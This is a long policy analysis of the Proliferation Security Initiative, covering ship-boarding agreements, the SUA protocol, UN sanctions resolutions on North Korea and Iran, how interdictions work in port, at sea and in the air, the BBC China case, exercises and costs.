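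- The Bahamas have two hours to confirm or deny the ship's nationality. The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* has no clause that treats silence as consent, and in February 2011, two and a half years after the signing, it was still not in force.

In the Marshall Islands and Belize agreements, the time limit starts when the flag state acknowledges the request. Both agreements require prompt acknowledgement, but a registry that never acknowledged a request could argue that the time limit had not started.

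The agreements also give the United States much more power to board ships than to seize cargo. American officers could be searching the hold within hours and still have to wait for another government to decide what happens to the cargo. If they find suspect cargo on a Marshall Islands ship, they can ask for authority to detain the ship, but must then wait for instructions. If the Marshall Islands don't answer a request, the officers are authorised only to search. The flag state keeps the primary right to seize the cargo and prosecute, though it can waive this right in favour of the United States. Under the U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus*, jurisdiction likewise rests with the flag state unless it consents otherwise, and the Belize agreement has no waiver clause.

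The agreements cover only ships in commercial or private use. The Marshall Islands, Belize, Bahamas and Cyprus agreements also exclude certain ships on bareboat charter, in which the customer takes over the whole ship and supplies the crew. Some registries let a ship fly a second country's flag during such a charter, and an operator could use this to put the ship outside the agreement. The Croatian agreement normally exempts passenger ships on international routes within the Adriatic. It also requires American vessels to fly the Croatian flag during an operation.

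In 2013 Dunne found no public information on how many boardings had taken place under these agreements, or on how well they worked. No other member of the Operational Experts Group had signed one with any country. The National Academies doubted that such agreements would necessarily be easy to copy elsewhere, because they depend on underlying multilateral law. Liberia has since signed a separate agreement with the United States for joint operations against illegal fishing, drug trafficking and piracy, according to *Liberia, U.S. Sign Landmark Shiprider Agreement to Boost Maritime Security*, from Liberia's Ministry of Information.

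### Making the transport itself a crime

Consent to a search achieves little if the law doesn't forbid the cargo. In October 2005 states adopted a protocol to the SUA Convention (short for "suppression of unlawful acts"), a 1988 treaty on hijacking and other attacks on ships. The protocol has been in force since July 2010, and its parties must make it a crime to transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by sea. They must also criminalise the transport of two kinds of material for making weapons:

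- fissile material, if the carrier knows that its use will escape the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites
- equipment, materials or software that "significantly contributes" to making or delivering such a weapon, if the intention is to use it for that purpose

Knowledge and intention are hard to prove for dual-use goods, because the crew of a container ship rarely knows what is in the containers. The protocol is therefore easier to use against a smuggler who arranged the shipment than against the people who carried it.

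The protocol has its own boarding procedure, which resembles the American agreements but applies among all its parties. The flag state must expressly consent, unless it has declared in advance that four hours of silence will count as consent or that it accepts boardings in general. The flag state keeps jurisdiction over the ship and cargo. Parties must answer requests as quickly as possible, but they can refuse. As of 2013, some members of the Operational Experts Group had not signed the protocol, and fewer had ratified it than had signed it, so not all the states that organise the PSI were using the main treaty written to support it.

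The Beijing Convention of 2010, in force since July 2018, created matching crimes for aircraft. It has no boarding procedure like the one for ships, and it doesn't apply to military, customs or police aircraft. It is useful after a plane lands, because officials who find weapons materials aboard can charge someone with a crime.

### What the Security Council added

The Security Council can impose duties on states that never agreed to them, because all UN members must carry out its decisions. It used this power in Resolution 1540, which requires every state's controls on WMD-related goods to cover transit and trans-shipment as well as exports. The resolution doesn't authorise anyone to stop a foreign ship, and a call for states to interdict shipments was dropped after China objected. It still helps the PSI, because it obliges every state, including those outside the PSI, to adopt the kind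 of laws that PSI members only promise to review.

The Council went further against North Korea, in steps:

- In Resolution 1718 (October 2006) it banned trade with North Korea in listed nuclear, missile and other WMD-related goods. Paragraph 8 also called on states to inspect cargo where necessary.
- In Resolution 1874 (June 2009) it called on states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent (paragraph 12). A flag state that refuses must order the ship to a convenient port for inspection (paragraph 13), and a state that finds banned goods must seize them (paragraph 14).
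- In Resolution 2270 (March 2016) it required states to inspect all cargo to or from North Korea that passes through their territory, whether or not they suspect anything (paragraph 18).
- In Resolution 2375 (September 2017) it added a penalty. If a flag state neither allows an inspection nor sends the ship to port, the sanctions committee must consider blacklisting the ship, and if it does, the flag state must strike the ship from its register (paragraph 8).
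- In Resolution 2397 (December 2017) it required states to seize, inspect and impound any ship in their ports that they reasonably believe has been used to break the sanctions. They may do the same to ships "subject to [their] jurisdiction" in their territorial waters (paragraph 9).

The duty to seize, introduced in 2009, largely closed the legal gap exposed by the So San case, at least for banned North Korean cargo found during a lawful search. States can still have difficulty getting the legal authority to board a ship. In 2017 the United States circulated a draft resolution that would have let navies use force to board blacklisted ships on the high seas without the flag state's consent. China and Russia opposed it, and the final text kept the consent rule. The power to stop and search ships in territorial waters is also not entirely clear, because a ship in innocent passage may not be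 fully subject to the coastal state's jurisdiction.

The resolutions on Iran are milder. In Resolution 1737 (December 2006) the Council required states to prevent the supply of listed nuclear and missile goods to Iran from their territory, by their nationals, or on ships and aircraft under their flag. The lists came from two export control regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, so they are far more precise than the PSI's term "related materials". In 2007 the Council also banned arms exports from Iran.

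Resolution 1929 (June 2010) added provisions on inspections. Paragraph 14 only "calls upon" states to inspect suspect cargo on their own territory, although Dunne describes this as a requirement. Paragraph 15 notes that states may request inspections on the high seas with the flag state's consent. If the flag state refuses consent, it doesn't have to send the ship to port for inspection, as it would under the 2009 resolution on North Korea. But under paragraph 16, states must seize any banned items they find.

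These sanctions ended in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran, and governments now disagree about whether they are back in force. Resolution 2231 (2015), which endorsed the deal, let any participant report a serious breach, after which the old sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom reported a breach by Iran on 28 August 2025. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so the three governments and the United States regard them as back in force since the night of 27–28 September. Russia and China say that the Europeans had no right to use the procedure, partly because they had not kept their own side of the deal, and that the old resolutions remain void.

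The dispute changes little for American or European customs officers, because they can rely on their own governments' sanctions. It matters more in a state whose law bans only what the Security Council bans. A court there may have to decide whether Resolution 1929 is in force before it can rule on a seizure. A flag state that agrees with Russia can also refuse an inspection without conceding that it has breached any UN duty.

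### Does the initiative erode freedom of navigation?

Critics worry mainly that repeated boardings could change the law. Customary law develops from what states do and accept as lawful, so if powerful navies regularly stop merchant ships over suspicions about their cargo, states may come to treat this as normal. Critics can also point to what many call the "broken tail-light" approach, in which officials look for any available legal reason to stop a suspect shipment. Each step may be lawful, but a shipowner could fairly ask whether the stated reason is the real one. Ahlström also noted that the members' promise to stop suspect ships in their coastal waters could conflict with foreign ships' right of innocent passage.

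The initiative's defenders reply that it works only through consent and national law. This is a strong answer for the high seas, because a government that asks a flag state for permission to board also acknowledges that it needs permission. The boarding agreements also protect the existing rules in writing. The agreement with the Marshall Islands includes a clause that it doesn't prejudice either side's position on international law, and the one with Croatia commits the parties to respect freedom of navigation. The United States also has its own reasons to keep the seas open. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged the Senate in 2007 to ratify the Law of the Sea Convention, they argued that the navigation rights it codifies are essential for moving American forces around the world, and that the treaty supports the PSI.

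Pressure on flag states doesn't defeat this reply, since consent given under diplomatic pressure is normally still valid in law. The reply is weaker for the territorial sea. A coastal state that bans weapons cargo by law and then boards a ship in innocent passage acts under national law but without the flag state's consent, and most states think it has no right to board. If several PSI members did this, they would narrow the right of innocent passage, and other governments could do the same to cargoes they dislike for other reasons. However, most interdictions happen in port, where foreign ships have no right of innocent passage.

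### National law

Because so much of the work takes place in port, an interdiction usually depends on what local law allows customs officers to do. Security Council resolutions and treaties don't settle this by themselves. Dunne points out that the resolutions bind states, and that a company or a ship's captain normally has to obey them only once the state has written them into its own law. He cites a 1999 study that found only a handful of states had laws letting them comply automatically with Council decisions. The rest must pass new rules for each decision, and an officer who seizes goods before those rules are in place may lose in court.

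States that have put the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention into national law already have criminal offences and controls that cover much of the cargo the initiative targets. But those treaties also allow peaceful trade, and the hard cases are dual-use goods passing through a third country. A customs service may have full powers over exports but none over a container that is only changing ships. Its catch-all control may cover goods that local firms sell abroad but not foreign goods in transit. Or the law may let officers hold a container for inspection without making the shipment illegal, so they eventually have to release it.

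Other governments can look for such gaps in advance, because the Security Council committee that oversees Resolution 1540 compiles a matrix of each state's relevant laws. But an entry in the matrix shows only that a law exists, and customs officers may never have used it.

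## How an interdiction runs, from tip to seizure

Even a customs officer with full legal powers can't stop a shipment without knowing it is coming. Suppose a trading company buys vacuum pumps, which have many civilian uses but also work in a uranium enrichment plant. It ships them in a container through two foreign ports to a country with a secret nuclear programme. To stop the pumps, someone has to find out about the sale and tell a government that can act, and that government has to find the container before it moves on.

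Dunne wrote four hypothetical cases of this kind because governments reveal too little about real interdictions for much analysis. His cases are somewhat optimistic, since he assumes that the tip identifies the cargo and is strong enough to act on, and that the governments work well together. A real operation can fail on any of these points before anyone opens the container.

### Passing on the tip

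The government that learns of a shipment often has no power to stop it. According to *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2009), a study by former US officials who helped create the initiative, that government usually acts itself if it has the legal power and the means. Otherwise it alerts one or two governments that are better placed. One official quoted in the study calls interdictions "multinational, not multilateral", because a few governments settle the matter among themselves. According to Dunne, even the other members of the Operational Experts Group usually don't hear about an interdiction.

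The message normally goes through a channel that the two governments already use, such as their intelligence services, diplomats or police. Dunne thinks the choice of channel matters less than the speed of the response. The receiving government has to assess the information, decide what to do and get people to the right place, sometimes in very little time. A named contact point helps, as does a response plan, and New Zealand's foreign ministry published a model plan in 2007 for members to adapt. Without a plan, a request could easily sit in the wrong ministry until the ship has left port.

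Members promise in the Statement to exchange information quickly, but the Statement doesn't set up a common pool of intelligence. Such a pool would probably contain little of value. The National Institute for Public Policy warns that any intelligence shared among more than 90 states would be "lowest common denominator", presumably because each agency would contribute only what it was willing to let every member read. A leak could expose the source or prompt the smuggler to switch ships. With a bilateral tip, an agency can decide how much to tell one partner. Many members were also old allies that already had working channels when the initiative began, so they had little need for a new one.

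As a group, the members mostly share methods. At the experts' meetings, intelligence officers compare procedures and get to know one another, which helps when a real case comes up. By 2009 Germany was running a members-only website. The former officials wanted to add a library of lessons from past cases, and perhaps more sensitive material later if the site proved secure. They didn't think the site could replace the private channels.

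Under this arrangement, a state with a small intelligence service and no close ties to the governments that collect the most intelligence could endorse the Statement and then wait years for a request. Its officers would get little practice, and it might not notice gaps in its laws until a real shipment arrived. It would also struggle to check a tip. Dunne notes that a government's own intelligence can help support a suspicion, so a government that has none must either trust the sender or do nothing.

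States outside the initiative can also receive tips, and members aren't guaranteed any. For example, the United States has talked to China, which hasn't joined, about North Korean flights to Iran because the aircraft crossed Chinese airspace.

### Finding the container

Once the tip arrives, customs officers have to match it to one container, often among thousands on the same ship. They start with the manifest, the ship's cargo list. Ideally they receive it before the ship docks, because the port requires it or because they have asked for it. If they can't identify the container from the manifest, they may have no practical way to detain it. A tip that names a ship and a month is therefore much less useful than one that gives a container number.

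The manifest may be false. The National Institute for Public Policy reports that traffickers misdescribe their goods, hide behind front companies and sometimes use legitimate firms that don't know what they are handling. Even an accurate manifest might not help much, because an entry for vacuum pumps could look the same whether they are going to a food factory or an enrichment plant. Officers need other evidence about the buyer to tell the difference.

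### Choosing where to stop it

The pumps are easiest to stop in the country they leave from, where the government can refuse an export licence. In February 2005, for example, the United States warned a European government that a local company was about to send coolers to Iran that were suitable for a heavy-water reactor, a type that can produce plutonium for bombs. The government investigated and denied the licence. Goods are also fairly easy to stop at a land border, since customs law almost always allows officers to inspect what crosses it. Once the goods reach the buyer's country, they can no longer be intercepted under the initiative.

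Dunne's four cases are the harder ones in between. His ratings are one experienced official's judgement rather than data, but they explain a good deal about how governments behave.

| Where the stop happens | Time available | Suspicion required | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| In port, during transit | Short: the ship's stay in port | Relatively high | Relatively significant |
| In port, during trans-shipment | Much longer: the container waits on the quay or in a warehouse | Relatively low | Limited |
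| In international waters | Until the ship reaches its destination | High | Can be significant, for trade and politically |
| In the air | Much shorter than at sea | Relatively high | Mainly political, and highest if fighters force the aircraft to land |

In a transit case, the pumps are aboard a ship that is stopping to handle other cargo. Customs officers try to have the container taken off during the planned unloading so that the ship isn't delayed. They have to act quickly, and in many states they can legally intervene only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of UN sanctions. Dunne considers transit cases the most challenging operations that members commonly carry out.

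Cargo is much easier to intercept during trans-shipment. The container is already off the first ship and may wait some time for the next. Officers usually have wider powers over such cargo too. They can check the papers or look inside, then decide fairly quickly whether to release the container or investigate further. If they are wrong to suspect it, they have delayed one customer's goods but neither ship.

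The two port cases suggest that the required suspicion varies so much because officials want stronger evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences. The same tip might be enough to hold a container on the quay but not to pull it off a ship.

### Why boarding at sea is rare

Now suppose the pumps have left their last friendly port and the ship's next stop is the buyer's country. Dunne describes an operation that needs up to four governments and a shipping company. The government with the tip asks the flag state for permission to board. At the same time, it tries to persuade the ship's operator to divert, and sends a naval vessel towards the ship in case it needs one. It also asks a friendly state to open a port and the exporting country what is in the container. Any of the other governments, or the shipping company, can refuse or answer too late.

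Even with permission, the boarding team may not be able to search the cargo. Containers are stacked tightly, and sailors who arrive by helicopter or small boat have no crane to move them. Dunne says it is unclear how anyone would reach, open and search the right container at sea. The So San was easier to search because its missiles lay under sacks of cement.

The ship would therefore probably have to go to a port anyway. Few flag states have the legal power to order their ships to divert, and fewer still could enforce the order. The owner can just tell the captain to change course. So governments generally seek the flag state's consent to board a ship and the owner's consent to divert it, according to Dunne.

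All this makes ports the natural place for most interdictions. Ports have cranes, warehouses and customs officers who routinely search cargo, and comparatively few states have a navy that could do the job at sea. The five cases from 2005 to 2007 that American officials described at a meeting in 2008 fit this pattern. In the summary by the National Institute for Public Policy, one ended with the refused licence for the coolers, three with goods stopped on the way and returned, and one with a cancelled flight. None of the descriptions mentions a boarding at sea. The officials chose these cases, so they may not be typical, but a boarding would have been an obvious example to include if the officials had been free to discuss it.

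Smugglers can adapt. The National Institute for Public Policy found that they were increasingly avoiding members' ports and waters, and ships that flew members' flags. A smuggler who pays for a direct voyage can avoid trans-shipment, when cargo is easier to seize, and leave governments to intercept it at sea. Governments can still have the ship followed, which may worry its operator but doesn't stop the cargo.

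### Stopping an aircraft

According to the National Institute for Public Policy, traffickers have also been moving their most sensitive cargo by air. If the pumps go by air, a government has little time to react and can't search them until the plane lands. The easiest option is to refuse permission to fly over, but the tip has to arrive before the government grants that permission. In June 2007 an unnamed country refused to let a Syrian plane cross its airspace on a planned round trip to North Korea, after the United States shared its suspicion that the cargo was related to ballistic missiles. The flight never took place. But a refusal doesn't let officials inspect the cargo, and the seller keeps the goods and can try another route.

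A government can learn more by allowing the flight on condition that the plane lands for a search. Turkey required an Iranian cargo plane bound for Syria to make a "technical stop" at Diyarbakir, where officials found small arms, ammunition and mortar shells. (Dunne dates this to March 2012, but the news report he cites is from March 2011.) This wasn't a PSI case, since the weapons were conventional, but the method would be the same. Turkey had apparently decided by September 2007 to demand inspections of all cargo flights from Iran to Syria, so it didn't need a new tip for each plane. The pilot can still refuse the condition and avoid Turkish airspace.

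Sending fighters to force a plane down is the last resort. Members have rehearsed it several times, but Dunne thinks it is relatively unlikely to happen because of the political consequences and the publicity. States rarely even refuse permission to fly over, since the other country may retaliate against their aircraft.

### The broken tail-light

The "broken tail-light" approach is named after a police tactic. Officers who suspect a driver of carrying drugs but can't prove it may pull the car over for a faulty light. Customs officers might use a mistake in the pumps' customs declaration, or a breach of the port's conditions of entry, in the same way. Dunne puts the So San in this category because everyone was interested in its cargo, not its missing flag.

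This method mainly gives officers time to investigate. While they hold a container over a faulty form, they can ask the exporting country about the buyer, or look inside if the law allows a search on that ground. But such a minor offence may not justify keeping the goods. If the shipper corrects the form and officers have found nothing else, they may have to release the container.

The method also depends on smugglers being careless. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, by 2009 smugglers had been giving up stateless ships and making sure to fly a state's flag. When a smuggler's papers are correct and the ship is properly registered, officials have fewer minor faults to act on and must rely on the strength of the original tip.

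### Holding and disposing of the goods

After finding the pumps, the officers still have to show that the shipment breaks a law. This can take days or weeks, as they may need an engineer to identify the equipment and another government to explain who the buyer is. They need the power to demand documents and to detain the goods while they check. Many states lack this power, and Dunne recommends that members define a minimum set of laws that includes it. If officers find no sign that the shipping company was involved, they usually let the ship and its crew continue.

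After a successful interdiction, the state that stopped the goods either seizes and disposes of them or sends them back to the country they came from. Returns seem to be common. In November 2006 a government stopped chromium-nickel steel plates on their way from an Asian company to Iran, and the plates went back to the supplier country. In February 2007 port officials seized American-made test equipment bound for Syria and returned it to the United States. That April a shipment to Iran of sodium perchlorate, a chemical used to make rocket fuel, ended up in an Asian port, and the government there sent it back.

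Sending goods back can make legal sense. If the exporter broke any law, it was probably its own country's export law, so Dunne thinks the exporting state has the best chance of bringing a case. Returning the goods also spares the port state a trial and having to decide what to do with cargo such as rocket chemicals. But any prosecution then depends on the exporting government. If it doesn't investigate, the seller may get the goods back and ship them again by a safer route.

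### Who pays for a mistake

Sometimes the cargo is legitimate, and the pumps really are for a food factory. The shipper has then lost time and perhaps a customer. In some member states, the authority that stopped the goods may have to pay for storage and delay, which makes its officers reluctant to look for suspect cargo.

Governments rarely think about this liability when they endorse the Statement, Dunne says, and the Security Council has given it little attention. Several of its resolutions tell states to act on "reasonable grounds", but an officer whose department would have to pay for a mistake may well wait for something closer to proof, and by then the container could be gone.

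The state that acts on a tip also has to answer to the shipper if the tip is wrong, even though the state that sent it knows best how reliable the source is. The Statement has no clause on sharing the cost of a mistake. A port state that can't see the underlying intelligence therefore has good reason to be cautious, especially if an earlier tip from the same partner proved wrong.

Dunne recommends that officials not be liable when they act lawfully and on reasonable suspicion. This would remove much of the reluctance to act, but an innocent shipper might then have to bear the loss. Governments could avoid that by paying compensation from central funds instead of the customs budget, or by agreeing that whoever sent the tip will share the cost.

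### The BBC China

The interdiction of the BBC China in October 2003 is the best-known example of a ship diverting voluntarily. The ship's cargo included parts that Libya had bought for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sold weapons technology abroad, had made the parts at a secret factory in Malaysia. It had then trans-shipped them through Dubai, the kind of port where customs officers have the most time to act.

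The United States and Britain had the intelligence, and early that month they approached Germany, where the ship's owner was based, and Italy, which had a suitable port. Both agreed readily. A German official later told the National Institute for Public Policy that his government had not gone through any particular decision process because it had just committed itself to this kind of action in the Statement, though others dispute whether the operation was part of the initiative. The owner agreed to divert the ship. After passing through the Suez Canal, it went to the port of Taranto, where Italian authorities searched it and unloaded the suspect cargo.

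Accounts differ on whose permission the governments would have needed to board the ship at sea. The National Institute for Public Policy says the BBC China was German-flagged, giving Germany the authority to board and search it. Dunne says the ship was German-owned but flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, and the Congressional Research Service also calls it German-owned. Dunne's version fits the events better, since the four governments relied on the owner's cooperation and never had to use a flag state's powers.

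The former officials think the operation was a major reason Libya decided two months later to give up its nuclear weapons programme. They served in the administration that negotiated with Libya, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but catching the parts on their way there did make the programme harder for Libya to deny.

The conditions were unusually good. The intelligence was accurate, the four governments were close partners who had drafted the Statement together a month earlier, and the ship's owner was based in one of their countries and had no apparent stake in the cargo. If the owner had refused, and Dunne is right about the flag, the governments would have needed Antigua and Barbuda's permission to board. That country had not yet signed a boarding agreement with the United States.

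## Who does the work

Any state can join the initiative, but members share the work unevenly. The four governments behind the BBC China operation had all helped write the Statement, and all belong to the small group that runs the initiative.

### The Operational Experts Group

This inner group began with the 11 founding states. Canada, Norway, Russia and Singapore joined them in 2004, and a year later the members re-formed as the Operational Experts Group, according to Dunne. Argentina, Denmark, Greece, New Zealand and Turkey had joined by 2008, bringing the group to 20, and South Korea became the 21st member in November 2010. Dunne's list of the 21 includes Russia, which has since stopped taking part.

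The group meets once or twice a year, usually for two days. Officials split into sessions on enforcement, intelligence, law and exercises. They mostly discuss real cases, but also plan future activities and decide on new members. The other endorsing states, now more than 90, are not members of the group. In 2009 the group agreed to involve more of them, and it has since relied more on regional meetings, which nearby states can attend whether or not they belong to the group.

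The French foreign ministry describes the group's members as the "most active" and "strongly engaged" participants. Dunne found that not all 21 fit this description. He doesn't say which fall short, but he names seven that are particularly active: the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The group has no formal procedure for joining. A government talks to the existing members and probably gets in if it seems able and willing to contribute. Members that do little evidently keep their seats.

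The group also leaves out many of the places where shipments could be stopped. Dunne counts no members from Africa or the Middle East (though his table lists Turkey under the Middle East) and only one each from South America and South East Asia. He recommends adding states that handle a lot of transit and trans-shipment cargo. The United Arab Emirates, which has hosted exercises but is not a member of the group, is an obvious candidate because the Khan network sent its centrifuge parts through Dubai.

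### Who runs the exercises

Officials rehearse interdictions in exercises, which can be live, with real ships, aircraft or containers, or tabletop discussions of an imagined case. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 36 exercises between September 2003 and September 2008. According to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008), states outside the leading 20 hosted or co-hosted only six of them. When the FBI held a workshop in 2006 to teach police from member states to recognise WMD goods, it invited only the other 19 leading states.

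American agencies led or took part in 22 PSI activities in fiscal years 2009 to 2011, according to GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012). Fourteen included an exercise, and six of those exercises were PSI scenarios within one of three larger naval exercises: Panamax, around the Panama Canal; Phoenix Express, in the Mediterranean; and Saharan Express, off West Africa. The Defense Department encouraged its regional commands to add such scenarios because the ships and staff would already be there.

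The US Navy led three of the four live PSI exercises in 2012, and Japan hosted the fourth. Dunne says this reinforced the perception, "or misperception", that the PSI is an American military project. Some members of the experts group also complained to him that the military focus took attention and resources away from more realistic cases. But the Navy's share was high partly because it could easily add a PSI scenario to an exercise it was already leading. The count also leaves out a tabletop exercise in Dubai that March, in which Gulf states worked through how to intercept a container in port. No military forces took part, and Dunne thinks more exercises should be like it.

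Any count of exercises from this period is uncertain. Dunne, citing the State Department's public calendar, writes that there were none in 2011, but GAO lists seven. The calendar was evidently incomplete, and Dunne himself noticed that the Dubai exercise was missing from the public calendars for 2012.

Hosting is now much more even in the Asia-Pacific rotation. The six states that take turns as host have each run two exercises since 2014, so the United States has hosted only two of the 12. Singapore will start a third round in 2027. However, all six hosts belong to the experts group, and most states that attend do not send forces.

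Experts from 26 countries came to the Tokyo exercise in December 2025. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, only Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States sent forces to the live exercise at sea, and Japanese agencies ran the port exercise alone.

The most recent exercise, Maru 26, was similar. It brought 150 experts from 30 countries to Auckland in November 2026, according to VOA's *뉴질랜드서 30개국 ‘대량살무기 확산 차단 훈련’…대북 제재 결의 이행 강조* (2026). The New Zealand navy intercepted a mock smuggling ship in the harbour, with help from the US Coast Guard, Australian forces and New Zealand customs. TG&VN's *New Zealand đăng cai diễn tập an ninh hàng hải* (2026) mentions only one foreign vessel, a US Coast Guard ship. Officials then rehearsed what would happen once the suspect ship was in port. Maritime NZ's *Keeping our ports secure* (2026) says New Zealand's port security regulator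 led that part, working with customs, the defence force and the port company.

Even a very active member may contribute little to a particular exercise. Three New Zealand Defence Force personnel took part in Singapore's Deep Sabre exercise in 2021, all of them remotely, according to the force's list of its exercises (NZDF, *OIA 2026 5790 Exercise information*, 2026), though other New Zealand agencies may also have taken part. The number of participating countries is therefore a poor measure of how much each one did.

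The Mediterranean has its own forum, which France and Germany started in 2013 and Italy joined in 2023. Fourteen states attended its meeting in Toulon in April 2025, where French forces and customs officers searched a ship in a live exercise, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative's *2025 PSI Golden Isles exercise held in France* (2025). The initiative also lists recent regional events for the Balkans, the Nordic and Baltic states, South East Asia, the Western Hemisphere and Africa.

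The initiative's political meetings are a rough test of interest among the wider membership, because attending one requires no ships and little expertise. In 2008, when just over 90 states had endorsed the Statement, 88 participants went to Washington. In 2023, 66 of the 106 endorsing states joined the anniversary statement, according to the list published by the Proliferation Security Initiative, although the text required almost nothing new of them. Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Malaysia were among those that did not join. The 2008 and 2023 figures aren't strictly comparable, since a state could attend a meeting without joining its statement.

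### What the work costs

The only detailed spending figures come from the annual reports that American agencies must send to Congress, and GAO found that only the Defense Department had supplied all the required figures. The department spent about $519,000 on the initiative in the year covered by the 2011 report and planned to spend roughly $1 million a year after that.

| Agency | Amount | What it covered |
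|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | About $519,000 | Its PSI spending in the year covered by the 2011 report |
| Defense Department | $1,063,000, $1,123,000 and $973,000 | Minimum planned spending for fiscal years 2012, 2013 and 2014 |
| FBI | About $750,000 | Events in Hungary and Australia in fiscal year 2009 |
| Energy Department | $69,000 and $55,000 | Its PSI spending in fiscal years 2008 and 2009 |
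| Customs and Border Protection | About $35,000 | Spending it submitted for the 2010 report, which left the figure out |
| State Department | Under $10,000 | Support for events in fiscal year 2011, not counting travel |

The FBI spent more on two events than the Defense Department spent on the whole initiative in the year covered by the 2011 report. The FBI reported no figures for 2008 or 2010, and the State Department didn't track its spending, so total American spending could be well above the Defense Department's figures.

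Even a complete total would be small, because it would cover only costs that agencies can attribute to the PSI alone. These are mainly travel, conference fees, contractors and training materials. The Defense Department, for example, spent $31,400 on training aids and staff travel for its part in one Phoenix Express exercise, while the Navy's ordinary budget covered the ships. Nobody could say what share of the cost of ships and staff to charge to the PSI, because they also do other work. Customs officers who search containers for drugs and undeclared goods can also search them for centrifuge parts, and intelligence agencies would watch North Korea and Iran whether or not the initiative existed.

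The omitted costs can be far larger than the reported ones. In 2026 New Zealand sent a frigate and a supply ship, each with a helicopter, on a three-month deployment that included patrols to enforce UN sanctions on North Korea. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*, the frigate covered about 180,000 square nautical miles and monitored seven suspect vessels. The deployment served much the same purpose as the PSI but wouldn't appear in any PSI budget, because it was a sanctions patrol.

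The reported sums are therefore best read as the cost of running the initiative's meetings and exercises. That cost is low, but agencies have still lacked money for some PSI work. In 2008 the Defense Department had $800,000 a year to add PSI scenarios to existing exercises, and the staff who arranged the scenarios told GAO that this was too little for separate PSI exercises or large planning conferences. In 2011 the Colombian national police asked the FBI for PSI-related training, but the FBI turned them down for lack of money. Colombia had only recently endorsed the Statement, and such training is the kind of help the initiative is supposed to offer.

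### Why one lax port can undo the work of others

A state free-rides when it benefits from a shared effort without contributing to it. The other states' work usually still achieves something, but in interdiction it may achieve nothing, because smugglers can route shipments through the states that don't contribute.

Suppose a smuggler can trans-ship a container through any of three ports (the numbers here are invented). Two are strict and catch 30% of illicit shipments, while the third is lax and catches 2%. The routes cost the same and the smuggler knows the odds, so he chooses the lax port. If both strict ports double their effort and catch 60%, he still uses the lax port and his risk stays at 2%. If the lax port improves to just 10%, his risk rises fivefold.

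The smuggler's risk is the lowest of the three interception chances. If he had to pick a port at random, his risk would be their average, about 21%, and better controls at any port would raise it. A coalition could therefore report that its ports had become much stricter on average without making smuggling any riskier.

The result is different at a point that every shipment must pass, such as the only factory that makes a part. If inspectors there catch 30% of illicit orders, the smuggler can't avoid that risk by changing ports. Raising that rate to 60% makes every route riskier. Through the lax port, for example, the smuggler's overall risk of being caught rises from about 31% to about 61%.

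Real routes also differ in cost. Suppose the shipment is worth 100 to the smuggler if it arrives and nothing if it is caught, and using the lax port costs him an extra 30. He can then expect 68 from the lax port (98 minus 30) and 70 from a strict one, so he uses a strict port. The two strict ports can now raise his risk, but only if they act together, since he would otherwise switch to whichever one stayed at 30%. Once both reach 32%, the lax port is just as attractive, and further effort at the strict ports is wasted again.

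Intelligence has a larger effect. In the earlier example with routes of equal cost, suppose that other governments learn of one in four shipments through the lax port and that its customs service acts on every tip. The chance of interception there rises from 2% to about 27% (25%, plus 2% of the remaining three-quarters), even though the port has hardly improved its own screening. This is the best argument for the initiative's emphasis on contact points and quick decisions, although it assumes accurate tips and a willing government.

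A government may be unwilling to inspect cargo because it bears the costs while much of the benefit goes to other countries. A state with a lax port would have to pay for inspectors, delay legitimate trade and perhaps compensate shippers for mistakes. Stopping a weapons programme benefits many countries, some of which are much more worried about it than the port state is. The port may even earn fees from cargo that avoids stricter ports. So a government can find it worthwhile to endorse the Statement of Interdiction Principles and then inspect very little.

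The model is crude, because smugglers don't know the exact odds and a port may be lax about some goods but strict about others. But the former American officials who studied the initiative in 2009 found that smugglers were increasingly avoiding members' ports, waters and ships. The leading states should therefore get more from strengthening weak ports than from practicing further at their own.

### Help and persuasion in place of penalties

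The initiative's members try to make governments more able to act and to make refusal awkward, because the initiative can't fine a lax port or expel the state that runs it.

In exercises, officials learn which agency has the authority to hold a container and meet the people who may call them about a real shipment. In New Zealand, according to Maritime NZ, customs is responsible for cargo, the navy provides ships, and each port follows its own security plan. A rehearsal can expose a gap between these roles before a real case does. But states that haven't endorsed the Statement of Interdiction Principles can also attend, so members can't offer exercises as a reward for endorsing it, let alone for acting on it.

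Training is more targeted. In 2009 the FBI helped run three-day workshops for endorsing states in Asia and the Pacific and in the Middle East and North Africa. In 2011 the United States held tabletop exercises and workshops with Mongolia and with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, two small states with open registries. Such training is roughly the approach recommended in the model, though the money can run out quickly, as it did in Colombia. Training also does little when a government can inspect cargo but doesn't want to.

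The Critical Capabilities and Practices programme was meant to organise this help. The United States launched it in June 2011, partly because members worried that the initiative was losing momentum, and asked the experts group to share training, documents and other tools that any endorsing state could use. A workshop in Warsaw in 2012 drew 39 states, half of them from outside the experts group. Dunne found in 2013, however, that the programme had made no discernible contribution. Most members of the experts group had attended or helped with the events, but few had supplied ideas or materials, and there seemed to be no coherent plan for carrying out the programme.

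The programme has developed since then. In 2013 the members settled on four areas of work: prohibiting proliferation, inspecting and identifying cargo, seizing and disposing of it, and making decisions quickly. These closely match the points at which an interdiction can fail. The initiative's 2023 anniversary statement describes a library of tools and resources for endorsing states. Dunne's verdict is therefore out of date on whether the programme produced anything, but a library helps only if governments use it to change their laws and procedures, and the statement gives no examples of governments doing so.

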